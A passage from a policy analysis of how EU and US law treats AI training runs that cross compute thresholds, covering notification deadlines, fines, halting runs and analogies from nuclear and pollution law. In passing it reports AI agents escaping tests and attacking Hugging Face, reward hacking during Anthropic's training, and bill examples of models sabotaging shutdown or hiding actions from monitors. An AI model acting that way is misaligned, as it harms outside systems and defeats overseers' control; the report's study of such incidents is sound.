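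That reading makes the words "will be met" nearly redundant, because most training happens before release and a provider would nearly always have met the threshold by the time the duty applied. It would also leave no reason for recital 112 to mention what a provider can know before training ends.

The European Commission, however, reads the Act as requiring companies to notify it before a model is on the market. When the duties began to apply in August 2025, the Commission's guidelines gave companies two weeks to notify if they were training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". In its FAQ, the Commission also tells providers to notify it when they are developing such a model.

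On this view, the duty depends on an intention to sell in Europe, so it doesn't cover a model that a company means to keep for pure research. Internal use is not always exempt. Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it in processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that genuinely hasn't decided whether to launch in Europe has the strongest case for not notifying. Its two-week notification period might not begin until it decides, which could be months after the training run crosses the threshold.

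A Commission official's remark in autumn 2026 has made the position less clear. *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an article on the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico, reports that the Commission is investigating the two companies after their AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside systems. Some lawyers doubted that the Act covers models still under test. The official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

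Taken literally, the official's remark conflicts with a duty to notify before training ends. But the unnamed official was answering a question about incidents and did not mention Article 52. The written guidelines are better evidence of how the Commission would handle a missing notice, so a developer that intends to sell in Europe would take a risk by relying on the remark.

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. If a company released a model in June 2025 at 9×10^24 FLOP and trained it past 10^25 in late 2026, it could argue that it need not notify until August 2027. The guidelines do not address this case, and the Commission might well object that a grace period for old models was not meant to cover large amounts of new training.

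### Europe's fines depend on fault

A provider that misses the deadline breaches Article 52 regardless of what it knew. However, the European Commission may fine the provider only if it finds that the provider infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently", according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The European rule therefore combines two of the legal standards described earlier, because the duty to notify is strict but a fine requires at least negligence.

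The developer that extended its run on day 60 without recalculating its compute would probably be considered negligent. The Commission had told providers to monitor expected compute, and the developer could have found the new total with one multiplication. A developer whose cluster ran faster than planned has a slightly better excuse, though its logs would have recorded the higher speed for weeks.

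A miscount is most excusable when it results from a disagreement over classification. For example, a provider might leave out the compute used to generate some synthetic data because it reasonably believes the data is publicly accessible, while the AI Office disagrees. If the provider recorded its assumptions and method at the time, as the guidelines ask, it has a good defence against a charge of negligence.

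The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For developers with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which is a much larger share of turnover for small developers. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so the fine for a notice sent ten days late about a 5% overshoot should be far below the maximum.

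A provider that avoids a fine still has extra duties for its model. If it never notified the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself. Under the guidelines, the duties begin on the day the model met the condition, even if the designation comes later. The provider that discovers on day 100 that it crossed the threshold has therefore already been required to assess and mitigate risks for more than a month.

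Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), periods begin on the working day after the event. If the 5,000-chip run passes 10^25 on a Friday, the two weeks start on Monday, so the provider has about 17 days to notify. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day the conduct ended if it was continuing. A failure to notify seems to be continuing conduct, in which case the five years would not start while the provider stayed silent.

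The Commission has had the power to impose fines only since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that from that date the Commission could also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

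Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As described, neither set dealt with compute notices, so the requests offer little evidence of how the AI Office would treat a late notice.

### When does a run become the training of a frontier model?

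American laws and bills instead define a class of developer and impose duties on its members. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Like California's law, the bill counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 threshold, along with other "substantial" modifications.

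The word "initiated" is meant to cover runs planned to pass the threshold. A developer that starts a run designed to use 3×10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer on the first day, before any model above the threshold exists. The word is harder to apply to a run that was planned to stay below the threshold. The 50,000-chip developer could have become a frontier developer on day 1, when it started what turned out to be the training of a frontier model; on day 60, when it started an extension that was bound to pass 10^26 FLOP; or on day 67, when the run passed that threshold.

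Counting from day 1 gives absurd results. The 25,000-chip run in the first section reached the threshold on day 116, so a 90-day deadline would have expired more than three weeks before the developer had done anything that required notice. Day 60 fits the purpose of the word, since that is when the team began training that would produce a frontier model if it went to plan. Day 67 is the safest reading for a court that wants a date recorded in a log. The week between day 60 and day 67 matters little for a 90-day deadline, but it is half of a two-week one.

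A legislature could settle this by also covering a developer that "intends to use" more compute than the threshold. A developer that extended a run past the threshold would then be covered from the day the team approved the extension. It would have a weak argument that it intended ten more days of training and never thought about FLOP, because it chose the number of days. If the run passed the threshold because the cluster was faster than planned, nobody would have decided to use more compute, so the developer would be covered only once it had actually used it.

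The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as closely related to the bill. Where a state's definition uses the same words as the bill, a run begun below the threshold should be treated the same way. A state definition that includes the intention to cross the threshold would cover the extended run about a week sooner. The difference may not be large in practice, because these states mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and crossing the threshold is not in itself an incident.

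One gap in the July bill could matter for an accidental crossing. The bill defines a foundation model, the wider category that includes frontier models, as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A model still training on its developer's own cluster is arguably neither. The phrase is probably there to connect the bill to Congress's constitutional power over commerce, and the word "initiated" suggests that the drafters meant to include unfinished models, but a developer's lawyers would surely argue that they are not covered. Europe's definition of a provider raises the same difficulty.

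The other gap is that the bill does not mention continued pretraining by name. It would have to count as fine-tuning or as a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights. Months of extra pretraining are a different kind of change. A regulator would almost certainly want to count them, and the bill directs the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment. Until those criteria exist, a developer that took a finished model past 10^26 by pretraining it further could claim that the extra compute did not count.

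### The FRONTIER Act's 90 days

The bill's longest deadlines apply to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, must have had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company must publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor and register with the Commerce Department within 90 days after it "first qualifies" as a large developer or one year after enactment, whichever is later. Very large developers, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, have the same 90 days to engage an independent verification organisation, which would continuously assess their safety measures.

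Suppose the law has been in force for several years and the 50,000-chip developer already meets the financial tests. If it first qualifies on day 67, its deadline is day 157, nearly three months after the run ended. If it kept training until then, it would add about 1.35×10^26 FLOP, 1.5 times the compute it had planned for the whole run.

Even then, the Commerce Department would learn very little about the run. The registration form covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and has no field for a model or a FLOP total. The bill's reporting section does not require a developer to tell anyone that a run has passed 10^26 FLOP. A new registration would hint at such a run, but the department would get no hint from a company that was already registered.

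The table compares these notification periods with Europe's, using the European dates from the 5,000-chip run. It assumes that the team recalculated on day 60 in the first row and that nobody did in the second.

| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Last day for compliance | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, crossing known in advance | Decision to extend, day 60 | Day 74 | Compute estimate and method |
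| AI Act, crossing not known in advance | Threshold met, day 67 | Day 81 | Compute estimate and method |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), newly large developer | First qualifying, day 67 | Day 157 | Company details and contacts |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), any frontier developer | Release of the model | Day of release | Public report on the model |

Each company also gets the 90 days only once, not once per model. A large developer that trained a frontier model two years ago has already used them. Its published framework must apply to all its frontier models, so a new model that unexpectedly passes 10^26 falls under that framework the same day. The most experienced developers therefore get no time to adjust, which is defensible because they already have the staff and the documents. In Europe, the two weeks start again for each model.

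A smaller frontier developer that does not meet the financial tests has no registration deadline. It must publish a report when it releases the model, and it must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. These incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model. Passing a compute threshold is not one of them, so a small developer could legally pass 10^26 operations and store the weights without telling anyone.

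The general penalty for breaching the reporting section is up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Unlike Europe's Article 101, the penalty clause does not require intent or negligence. The bill protects developers from liability for false statements in a model's release report if they made them reasonably and in good faith, but it does not similarly protect a developer that misses a deadline because it miscounted its FLOP. Trahan's November revision may have changed any of these details.

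### Two American proposals from 2024

In 2024 the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have tied reporting more closely to training. Developers would have reported quarterly on their largest training runs, and American cloud companies would have reported when foreign customers used their chips to train large models. Neither rule took effect.

A quarterly report is convenient for companies, which can collect everything and file once, but it is a poor way to give prompt warning. If the 50,000-chip run passed 10^26 in the first week of a quarter, the report covering it might come three months later, about as late as registration under the FRONTIER Act. The report could give earlier warning only if it also covered planned runs, and even then the plans would not include an unplanned crossing.

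Cloud providers can see when a customer extends its contract, which a developer might overlook. A rule for them would need to cover contracts that change after signing, because a 60-day rental might look harmless at first but allow a much larger run once extended.

But a provider does not know how efficiently its customer uses the chips. At peak speed, 50,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 24. A provider that had to report based on the chips' theoretical maximum would therefore report the original 60-day contract, and the government would learn nothing new from the ten-day extension. If the provider assumed 35% utilisation instead, the extension would trigger the report, but the provider would be guessing, because only the customer can measure utilisation.

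### Whether any of these laws requires a stop

No enacted law discussed here, in Europe or in the three states, requires a developer to stop training because its model has passed a compute threshold, and neither does the July FRONTIER Act. The developer in the example may lawfully continue training from day 67 to day 70, or for another year, if it meets the duties that come with the larger total.

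In Europe, sending the notice does not suspend the run. The new procedural rules allow the Commission to order urgent interim measures if it sees a risk of serious harm and a first examination suggests a breach of the Act. The example in the rules is keeping a model off the market, which would not interrupt training.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer because, once its deadline has passed, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has filed its registration statement and paid a fee. This bans training until the developer registers, but no official has to approve the model. The specific penalty for violating the ban is $10,000 a day. At the $1.60 per chip-hour used earlier, 50,000 chips cost $1.92 million a day, so the fine would add about half a percent to the cost of the run. The general penalty of up to $1 million a day would be a stronger deterrent,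 and it might also apply because registration falls within the same section of the bill.

The bill would also allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development by emergency order, but only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A total of 1.05×10^26 FLOP would not establish that risk.

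## What it means to halt a training run

A duty to halt would require a developer to stop adding training compute once its model passed a threshold, and to get an authority's permission before adding more. Stopping the run is easy because hardware fails so often on large clusters that training software has to be able to stop and restart at almost any point. Deciding what should happen to the chips and the saved weights is harder. The chips cost money even when idle, and halting the run does not make the saved weights less capable.

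### Stopping the run

Each training step in the 50,000-chip run takes about nine seconds. An engineer stops the run by having the software finish the current step and save a checkpoint.

The checkpoint holds the weights and, for each weight, two running averages that common training methods use to guide the next adjustment. It also records the run's place in the training data and in the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments. At four bytes per number, the weights and averages take up 6 terabytes, which a storage system that accepts 100 gigabytes per second can write in a minute. The engineers check that the copy loads properly and end the job. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, can then give the 50,000 chips to another team.

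If someone cut the power, the developer would lose only the work done since the last routine checkpoint. With hourly saves, the loss would be at most about 6×10^22 FLOP, or $100,000 of chip time at $2 per chip-hour.

A developer can also program the stop in advance. Step 666,667 takes this run past 10^26 FLOP, so a job set to end there would overshoot by less than 1.5×10^20 FLOP, or 1.5 millionths of the threshold. If the halt depends on people, each day the team takes to notice the crossing, or an official takes to draft an order, adds 1.5×10^24 FLOP, or 1.5% of the threshold.

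Reinforcement learning is harder to stop because the model is also acting while it trains. It may be running code or using other tools in thousands of practice environments at once, and the engineers have to end those sessions as well as the weight updates. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it first paused inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. A rule that only forbade further training compute would not have covered a run that was only testing a model.

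Halting a training run does not undo the computation already done. If the 50,000-chip developer stops as it crosses the threshold on day 67, it still has a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The halt prevents only the last three days of the extension, less than 5% of the total.

The developer can, however, go back to an older copy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task, during reinforcement learning for Mythos Preview. It discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. The 50,000-chip developer could likewise return to its day-60 checkpoint, which took 9×10^25 FLOP. The counting principles described earlier suggest that the discarded week would not count towards that older model. The developer might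 still keep its new legal duties, because the July FRONTIER Act covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, and the company would have trained one even if it discarded the weights.

### Who may use the saved weights

An order that only stops training leaves the developer free to use the checkpoint. The developer could run the model inside the company, have it write code, or use its answers to train a smaller model. It could even release the model, if no other rule prevented that.

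Sealing the weights goes further, since nobody may then run, copy or train them without permission. The developer would move the checkpoint to storage that ordinary employees can't reach, remove the copies left on the cluster, and log every access. It might also encrypt the weights and give an outside body part of the key. The seal depends on the developer's control over copies, because the weights alone, at about one terabyte in a 16-bit format, fit on a single drive.

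A seal that covered only weights trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would also leave the developer free to use a model almost identical to the sealed one. The checkpoint from the end of day 66 took about 9.9×10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and it is practically the same as the one saved on day 67. To have any effect, the order would need to cover the earlier checkpoints from the same run, and the law would then restrict weights that never crossed the threshold.

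If the developer deleted the day-67 weights, it could replace them only by repeating 67 days of training, which costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. Deletion would also destroy the model that a regulator might want to test, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that no copy had survived. A developer that expected to lose its weights would have a strong reason to keep quiet about a miscount.

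Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that the pending bill would require a company that received an emergency order to preserve the model's weights and operational records, and would let officials check its compliance through audits and inspections.

Any seal on a model's weights during a halt needs an exception for testing. A halt is meant to give somebody time to decide whether training may continue, and that person will learn little from a model nobody can run. Evaluators can test the model without changing its weights, so testing does not train it further.

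A law could also bar one use of a model's weights for a limited time. In his November outline, Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own, according to Infocom. During the wait, evaluators could work on the model and the company could begin other training.

### What a halt costs

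At $2 per chip-hour, a round figure somewhat above the $1.60 used earlier, the 50,000 chips cost $2.4 million a day. Two weeks of idling would cost about $34 million, nearly a quarter of the $144 million planned for the original 60-day run. If the developer rents the chips, it pays this to the cloud company whether or not it uses them. If it owns them, the money is already spent and the loss is two weeks of their useful life. Switching them off would save only about $1.6 million in electricity over the two weeks, based on a draw of about 70 megawatts with cooling and a price of $70 per megawatt-hour.

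The developer would rarely leave the chips idle, since most companies of this size have a queue of smaller jobs. If that other work were worth 70% as much as the main run, the two-week wait would cost about $10 million. The 70% figure may be too high, because finding work for a whole cluster at short notice is harder than for a few racks, and the large run can't restart until the scheduler has assembled all 50,000 chips again.

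The table gives the chip costs of the developer's options from the moment it crosses the threshold, with three days of its extension left.

| Choice on day 67 | Further chip cost |
|---|---|
| Continue to day 70 without a halt | $7.5 million |
| End the run and keep the checkpoint | None |
| Wait two weeks with idle chips, then finish | $41 million |
| Wait two weeks with other work worth 70% as much, then finish | $18 million |
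| Delete the weights and repeat the whole 70-day run | $168 million |

A developer free to use its checkpoint would almost certainly end the run on day 67, since few companies would pay $34 million in idle time to protect $7.5 million of training. A duty that only stops training therefore costs little when a run passes the threshold near its end, but would cost far more if the run were only halfway through. Under a seal, the developer also couldn't use $160 million of finished work, and the cost would depend mainly on how fast the authority decided.

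Chip prices also leave out the value of time. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial in a race whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard, two weeks is a modest loss, but a company that waited three months for permission could lose its lead.

### The pauses of 2026

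Developers stopped or postponed several kinds of training in 2026, though none of the pauses described here had anything to do with a compute threshold. OpenAI's began after the Hugging Face attack. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date on which the large run restarted, under new security requirements, and adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. (Astra is the model whose cyber abilities prompted much of the extra caution.)

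OpenAI gave no figures for these measures, saying only that they had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the company's chips stayed in use because it moved its workloads one by one to more secure systems and gave priority to safety research. According to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also voluntarily told the government that it would delay Astra's release. Nothing in the accounts suggests that it needed anyone's permission to resume.

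Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks, for several weeks in the summer. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, though some environments still needed human review. In April it had frozen changes to its production environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat.

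Anthropic's latest delay came before training had started. The company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards and the security of its weights. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. A delay is least disruptive at this stage because the developer has no partly trained model to protect and can plan other work for the chips.

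These pauses suggest that a halt is technically ordinary and that developers can survive one. They are weaker evidence about a legal duty, since each company chose when to stop, which jobs to exempt and when it was satisfied. In February, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, as Axios notes.

One of OpenAI's new internal rules comes closer to what a statute might require. When the company's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. A compute rule could similarly require a developer to stop a run once it can no longer show that the total is below the threshold.

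### Who could order a halt

Hashim and colleagues describe an emergency halting power in the SAFE AI Act draft. The Commerce Secretary could use it only after deciding that a particular model warranted an order, and passing 10^26 FLOP would be weak grounds for that decision. The draft's power to limit inputs would be better suited to a run that exceeds its planned compute, but it would probably be among the measures that take effect after 18 months.

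Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Anadolu Agency's examples include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might first order the company to restrict access or reduce the system's computing power. Broadband Breakfast puts the penalty for defying an emergency order at up to $20 million a day, about eight times the daily cost of running the 50,000 chips, so few developers would choose to pay it and continue.

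But the bill would almost certainly not apply to the developer in the example. A model in training has no outside users and no revenue, so it would not meet the bill's coverage criteria. A covered incident must also happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach, which became public two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test with an unreleased model.

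Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would require a judge's order to block a model's release or use. The order would have to be based on a danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Because the law firm mentions only release and use, it is doubtful that a judge could interrupt training at all.

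The government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June came instead through export controls, which the government lifted on the 30th, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The suspension interrupted the use of finished models, not a training run, but it showed how quickly officials could act without a court.

In September, three senators were discussing a different arrangement, in which the government could block the release of an unsafe model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If a legislature extended either arrangement to training, a requirement that the government win first would let the run continue during the hearing, and the 50,000-chip cluster would add 2.1×10^25 FLOP every two weeks. The run would stay stopped if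 the company had to sue first, and a mistaken order would cost the company up to $34 million over the same period.

Amodei's outline would let regulators block training, but he opposes a general halt. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

Two proposals from outside Congress would control training more directly. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that would have created a new federal agency and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. At the upper levels, a developer would have needed separate permits to train a model, hold its weights and deploy it, and a new permit after any substantial change to the model. Under the bill, a developer whose model reached a higher level than planned would have lacked the permit for further training. It would probably also have lacked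 the permit to keep the weights it already had, so stopping the run would not by itself have brought it into compliance.

In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as likely to be disastrous, published a draft international agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, and require monitoring of runs from 10^22 upwards. A 500-chip version of the example run, planned at 9×10^23 and extended by ten days, would reach 10^24 on day 67. The run would pass 10^22 on its first day, so monitors should already know about it and could object to the extension before it started. If the run reached 10^24, the developer would have to end it rather than pause it, because no permission to continue would be available under the ban.

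### What happens when a reactor passes a safety limit

An American nuclear safety rule works much as a duty to halt a training run would. Section 50.36 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules requires every reactor licence to set safety limits on variables such as cooling system pressure, to protect the barriers around radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the Commission, investigate the cause and record what it will do to prevent a repetition. The reactor stays shut until the Commission authorises a restart.

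The rule applies whether or not the operator was at fault. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $1 million in revenue each day it is shut down, which is the same order of magnitude as the cost of idling a training cluster.

Section 50.36 is also meant to make this situation rare. Operators must set automatic protection systems to act before the variable reaches the safety limit, so a reactor normally shuts down with some margin left. After less serious departures from the licence conditions, the operator may follow an agreed remedy instead of shutting down. Similar reasoning applies to small accidental overshoots in other fields.

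A compute law could easily require the same kind of automatic stop. If the 50,000-chip job were set to end at 9.8×10^25 FLOP, it would stop during day 66, and someone would have to deliberately raise the limit before the run could cross the threshold. That would prevent most of the accidents described earlier, such as an extension nobody recalculated or a cluster that ran faster than planned. It would not catch a developer that had left synthetic data out of its compute count, because the stop would rely on the same faulty total.

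The comparison is weaker for the review before restart. A reactor that has exceeded its pressure limit may have damaged pipes, and its operator has to find out why the automatic protection failed, so the review has a clear purpose. A training run that has passed 10^26 FLOP has not damaged anything, and the review would mean correcting the compute figures and perhaps testing the model. An authority could correct the figures in a day or two. Testing could take months, and a law that required it would need to specify what result would allow training to resume.

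### Research that must stop after an unexpected result

Biology offers an example of a stopping rule based on an experiment's results. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) attached a condition to a grant that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, was using to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. If an engineered virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, the researchers had to stop all experiments with those viruses and send NIH the data.

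The condition led to a dispute over measurement. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that one experiment in mice had produced a result EcoHealth should have reported at once. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report, and that the experiment had measured viral genetic material, not the growth of live virus. The government barred the group from federal funding in January 2025, partly over its reporting. The two sides disagreed about what the seemingly precise tenfold threshold applied to, and a FLOP threshold is open to the same kind of dispute.

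General federal policy on such research is less settled. In 2024 the White House science office issued a policy under which researchers were expected to keep assessing their work as results came in, not just when they applied for funding. The day before it was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. He also told the science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so the 2024 policy is more useful as an example of how to write a stopping rule than as a guide to what laboratories must now do.

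The coronavirus researchers could not know how fast a new virus would grow until they had made it, so a duty to stop once they saw the result was the only way to limit what followed. A developer, however, can calculate its FLOP total before it extends a run, and reaching the threshold will be no more dangerous than the forecast suggested. The closer parallel in AI is a model that shows an unexpected ability halfway through training. Amodei's capability limits are meant for that case, where a halt could keep the developer from strengthening an ability it had not yet learned to control.

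## The upset and malfunction defences, element by element

A law that prohibited training past a threshold without permission would need a rule for developers that crossed it by accident. A training licence would raise this problem, and so would a compute limit that CAISI set for one company under the draft SAFE AI Act. American pollution law has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s, because a factory can exceed its permit limits even when its staff make no mistake. It allows an affirmative defence, but under strict conditions that few unplanned crossings would meet.

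### Why pollution permits needed an excuse

A company that discharges waste into American waters needs a permit that limits the pollutants in the waste. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to base these limits on what a plant could achieve with the "best practicable control technology currently available". It studied plants that used good equipment, analysed how much their discharges varied, and set a limit that a well-run plant would meet nearly all the time.

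Oil companies with platforms in Cook Inlet, Alaska, went to court over the few days a year when even a well-run platform would exceed its discharge limits. In *Marathon Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on the agency's own statistics. A platform that made exemplary use of the technology would meet the limit for oily water draining off its decks 97.5% of the time and the limit for water pumped up with the oil 99% of the time. It would therefore breach the first limit about nine days a year and the second about four. The EPA could have avoided these breaches only by setting a limit loose enough to cover every possible breakdown, which the court thought would be "so liberal as to be worthless as a control standard".

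The EPA wanted to handle upsets informally, by not prosecuting companies that were blameless. The judges objected that the agency might prosecute anyway, and that any concerned citizen could sue over the breach even if the agency thought the case should not go forward. Once a case began, a court could not dismiss it on the ground that the breach had been unavoidable. The statute required only the best practicable technology, so a permit that required perfect compliance went beyond the statute. The court ordered the EPA to write upset provisions into the permits, and said the agency could make the company prove that it couldn't have prevented the upset.

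The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a year later in *Weyerhaeuser Company v. Douglas M. Costle* (1978). Paper makers had challenged the limits for some 300 plants, partly because the EPA had refused to include an "excursion provision", another name for the same kind of excuse. The court upheld the refusal, relying on a recent EPA policy and on Congress's wish for new technology and for "swift and direct" enforcement. A company with a ready excuse has less reason to buy better equipment, and each excuse adds another issue to litigate.

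When mill owners brought a similar challenge in the Eighth Circuit, the court (1979) described the two rulings as "recent, and conflicting". According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the EPA argued that the data behind the limits already included the excursions. If so, a separate excuse would allow for them twice. A compute law could make the same mistake. If a legislature cared about models above 10^26 FLOP but required a licence only above 1.3×10^26, to allow for miscounts of up to 30%, a defence for miscounts would repeat an allowance that the threshold already contains.

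The EPA put an upset defence, which industry had asked for, into its permit rules, and the government later used it to argue for strict limits. In a Supreme Court brief, the Justice Department defended limits that the agency had based on data from two plants, with an allowance for normal variation. It relied on a lower court's finding that any discharge above those limits would either come from a problem the plant could correct or fall under the upset defence.

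### What a company must prove under the water rule

Section 122.41(n) of the EPA's regulations defines an upset as an "exceptional incident in which there is unintentional and temporary noncompliance" because of factors beyond the permit holder's reasonable control. The definition excludes noncompliance to the extent caused by operational error, badly designed or inadequate treatment facilities, a lack of preventive maintenance, or careless or improper operation.

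The permit holder has the burden of proof. It must show, with signed operating logs made at the time or other relevant evidence, that an upset occurred and what caused it. It must also show that it was operating the plant properly, that it gave notice of the upset, and that it took all reasonable steps to limit any harmful discharge. If it succeeds, it has a complete defence to an action over the breach. Any view the agency reaches before bringing an action is not final, so the permit holder can't settle the matter early by asking a court to review it.

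The company must report the upset orally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, and in writing within five days. The written report must give the cause, the exact dates and times, how long the problem should last if it continues, and what the company is doing to stop it happening again. Notice is one of the conditions the company must prove, so a blameless company that first reports on the third day loses the defence. *Prompt Reporting is Key to the Upset Defense*, a note by the law firm Williams Mullen on a South Carolina case, calls the defence nuanced and difficult to assert successfully.

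The upset defence covers only technology-based limits, which the EPA derives from what treatment equipment can achieve. It does not excuse a breach of the stricter limits that a permit may also contain to protect a particular river or bay. This follows from the reasoning in *Marathon Oil*. A company can fairly complain that a limit based on the performance of good equipment ignores the days when good equipment fails, but that complaint does not apply to a limit based on what fish can survive.

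Other conditions in the same regulation keep the defence narrow. Every breach of a permit is a violation, whatever its cause, and each can bring civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. Negligence and knowledge matter mainly for criminal penalties, and each raises them. A company cannot defend a breach by arguing that it would have had to halt or reduce its activity to comply. It must also give advance notice of any planned change that may lead to a breach.

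A deliberate breach falls under a separate rule on "bypass", the intentional diversion of waste around the treatment equipment. If a bypass would break the limits, the rule allows it only if the company had no feasible alternative and needed it to prevent death, injury or severe property damage. A company that expects to need a bypass must give notice ten days ahead if possible. Economic loss from production delays does not count as severe property damage, but in *Marathon Oil* the judges accepted that closing an oil well could count, because it might damage the reservoir and lose some of the oil for good.

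### The air rules on emergencies and malfunctions

Air permits have a similar defence for an "emergency", in section 70.6(g). The EPA removed it in 2023 and restored it in June 2026 after losing in court, as its *Rescission of Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Rule* (2026) explains. An emergency is a situation caused by a sudden event that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled, such as a natural disaster, and that requires immediate action to get the plant running normally again. This is a little narrower than the water rule, which does not require the cause to be sudden or unforeseeable. Like the water rule, the air defence covers only technology-based limits, and its exclusions are nearly the same.

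According to the eCFR, the company must show, with signed logs from the time or other relevant evidence, that it identified the cause, operated the plant properly, and took all reasonable steps to minimise emissions during the emergency. It must also notify the authority within two working days or lose the defence.

Those two working days run from the moment emissions exceeded the limit, while the 24 hours in the water rule run from the moment the company became aware. The 50,000-chip developer that extended its run passed 10^26 FLOP on day 67 and learned of it on day 100. Its notice would be due on day 101 under the water wording, but on about day 69 under the air wording, a month before the company knew.

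Because the clock starts at awareness, a company could try to delay it by not checking its meters. The other conditions deal with most of that risk, because a plant that nobody was monitoring was not operating properly. eCFR's *Permit content*, which covers the permits that the EPA issues itself, includes the emergency defence alongside detailed duties to monitor emissions and keep the records for at least five years.

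The EPA's standards for hazardous air pollutants use a third term, "malfunction". Section 63.2 defines it as a sudden, infrequent and not reasonably preventable failure of pollution control or monitoring equipment, of process equipment, or of a process to operate normally. The failure must cause, or be able to cause, a breach of the emission limits. The definition only identifies events that other provisions may treat differently, and does not itself excuse a breach.

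This definition of malfunction, as given in the eCFR, covers monitoring equipment, which matters for a training run. The parallel definition for new sources of air pollution, also in the eCFR, lists control equipment, process equipment and processes, but not monitoring equipment. A broken meter could therefore be a malfunction under one air rule but not the other.

Second, a failure "caused in part" by poor maintenance or careless operation is not a malfunction. The water rule excludes noncompliance only "to the extent" that carelessness caused it, so the blame could be divided. Suppose a meter starts to read low after its maker sends out a faulty software update, and the plant then ignores a message asking customers to reinstall the old version. The plant might still have an excuse under the water rule for the days before the message arrived, but under the malfunction wording its carelessness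 could disqualify the whole failure.

### Applying the elements to a training run

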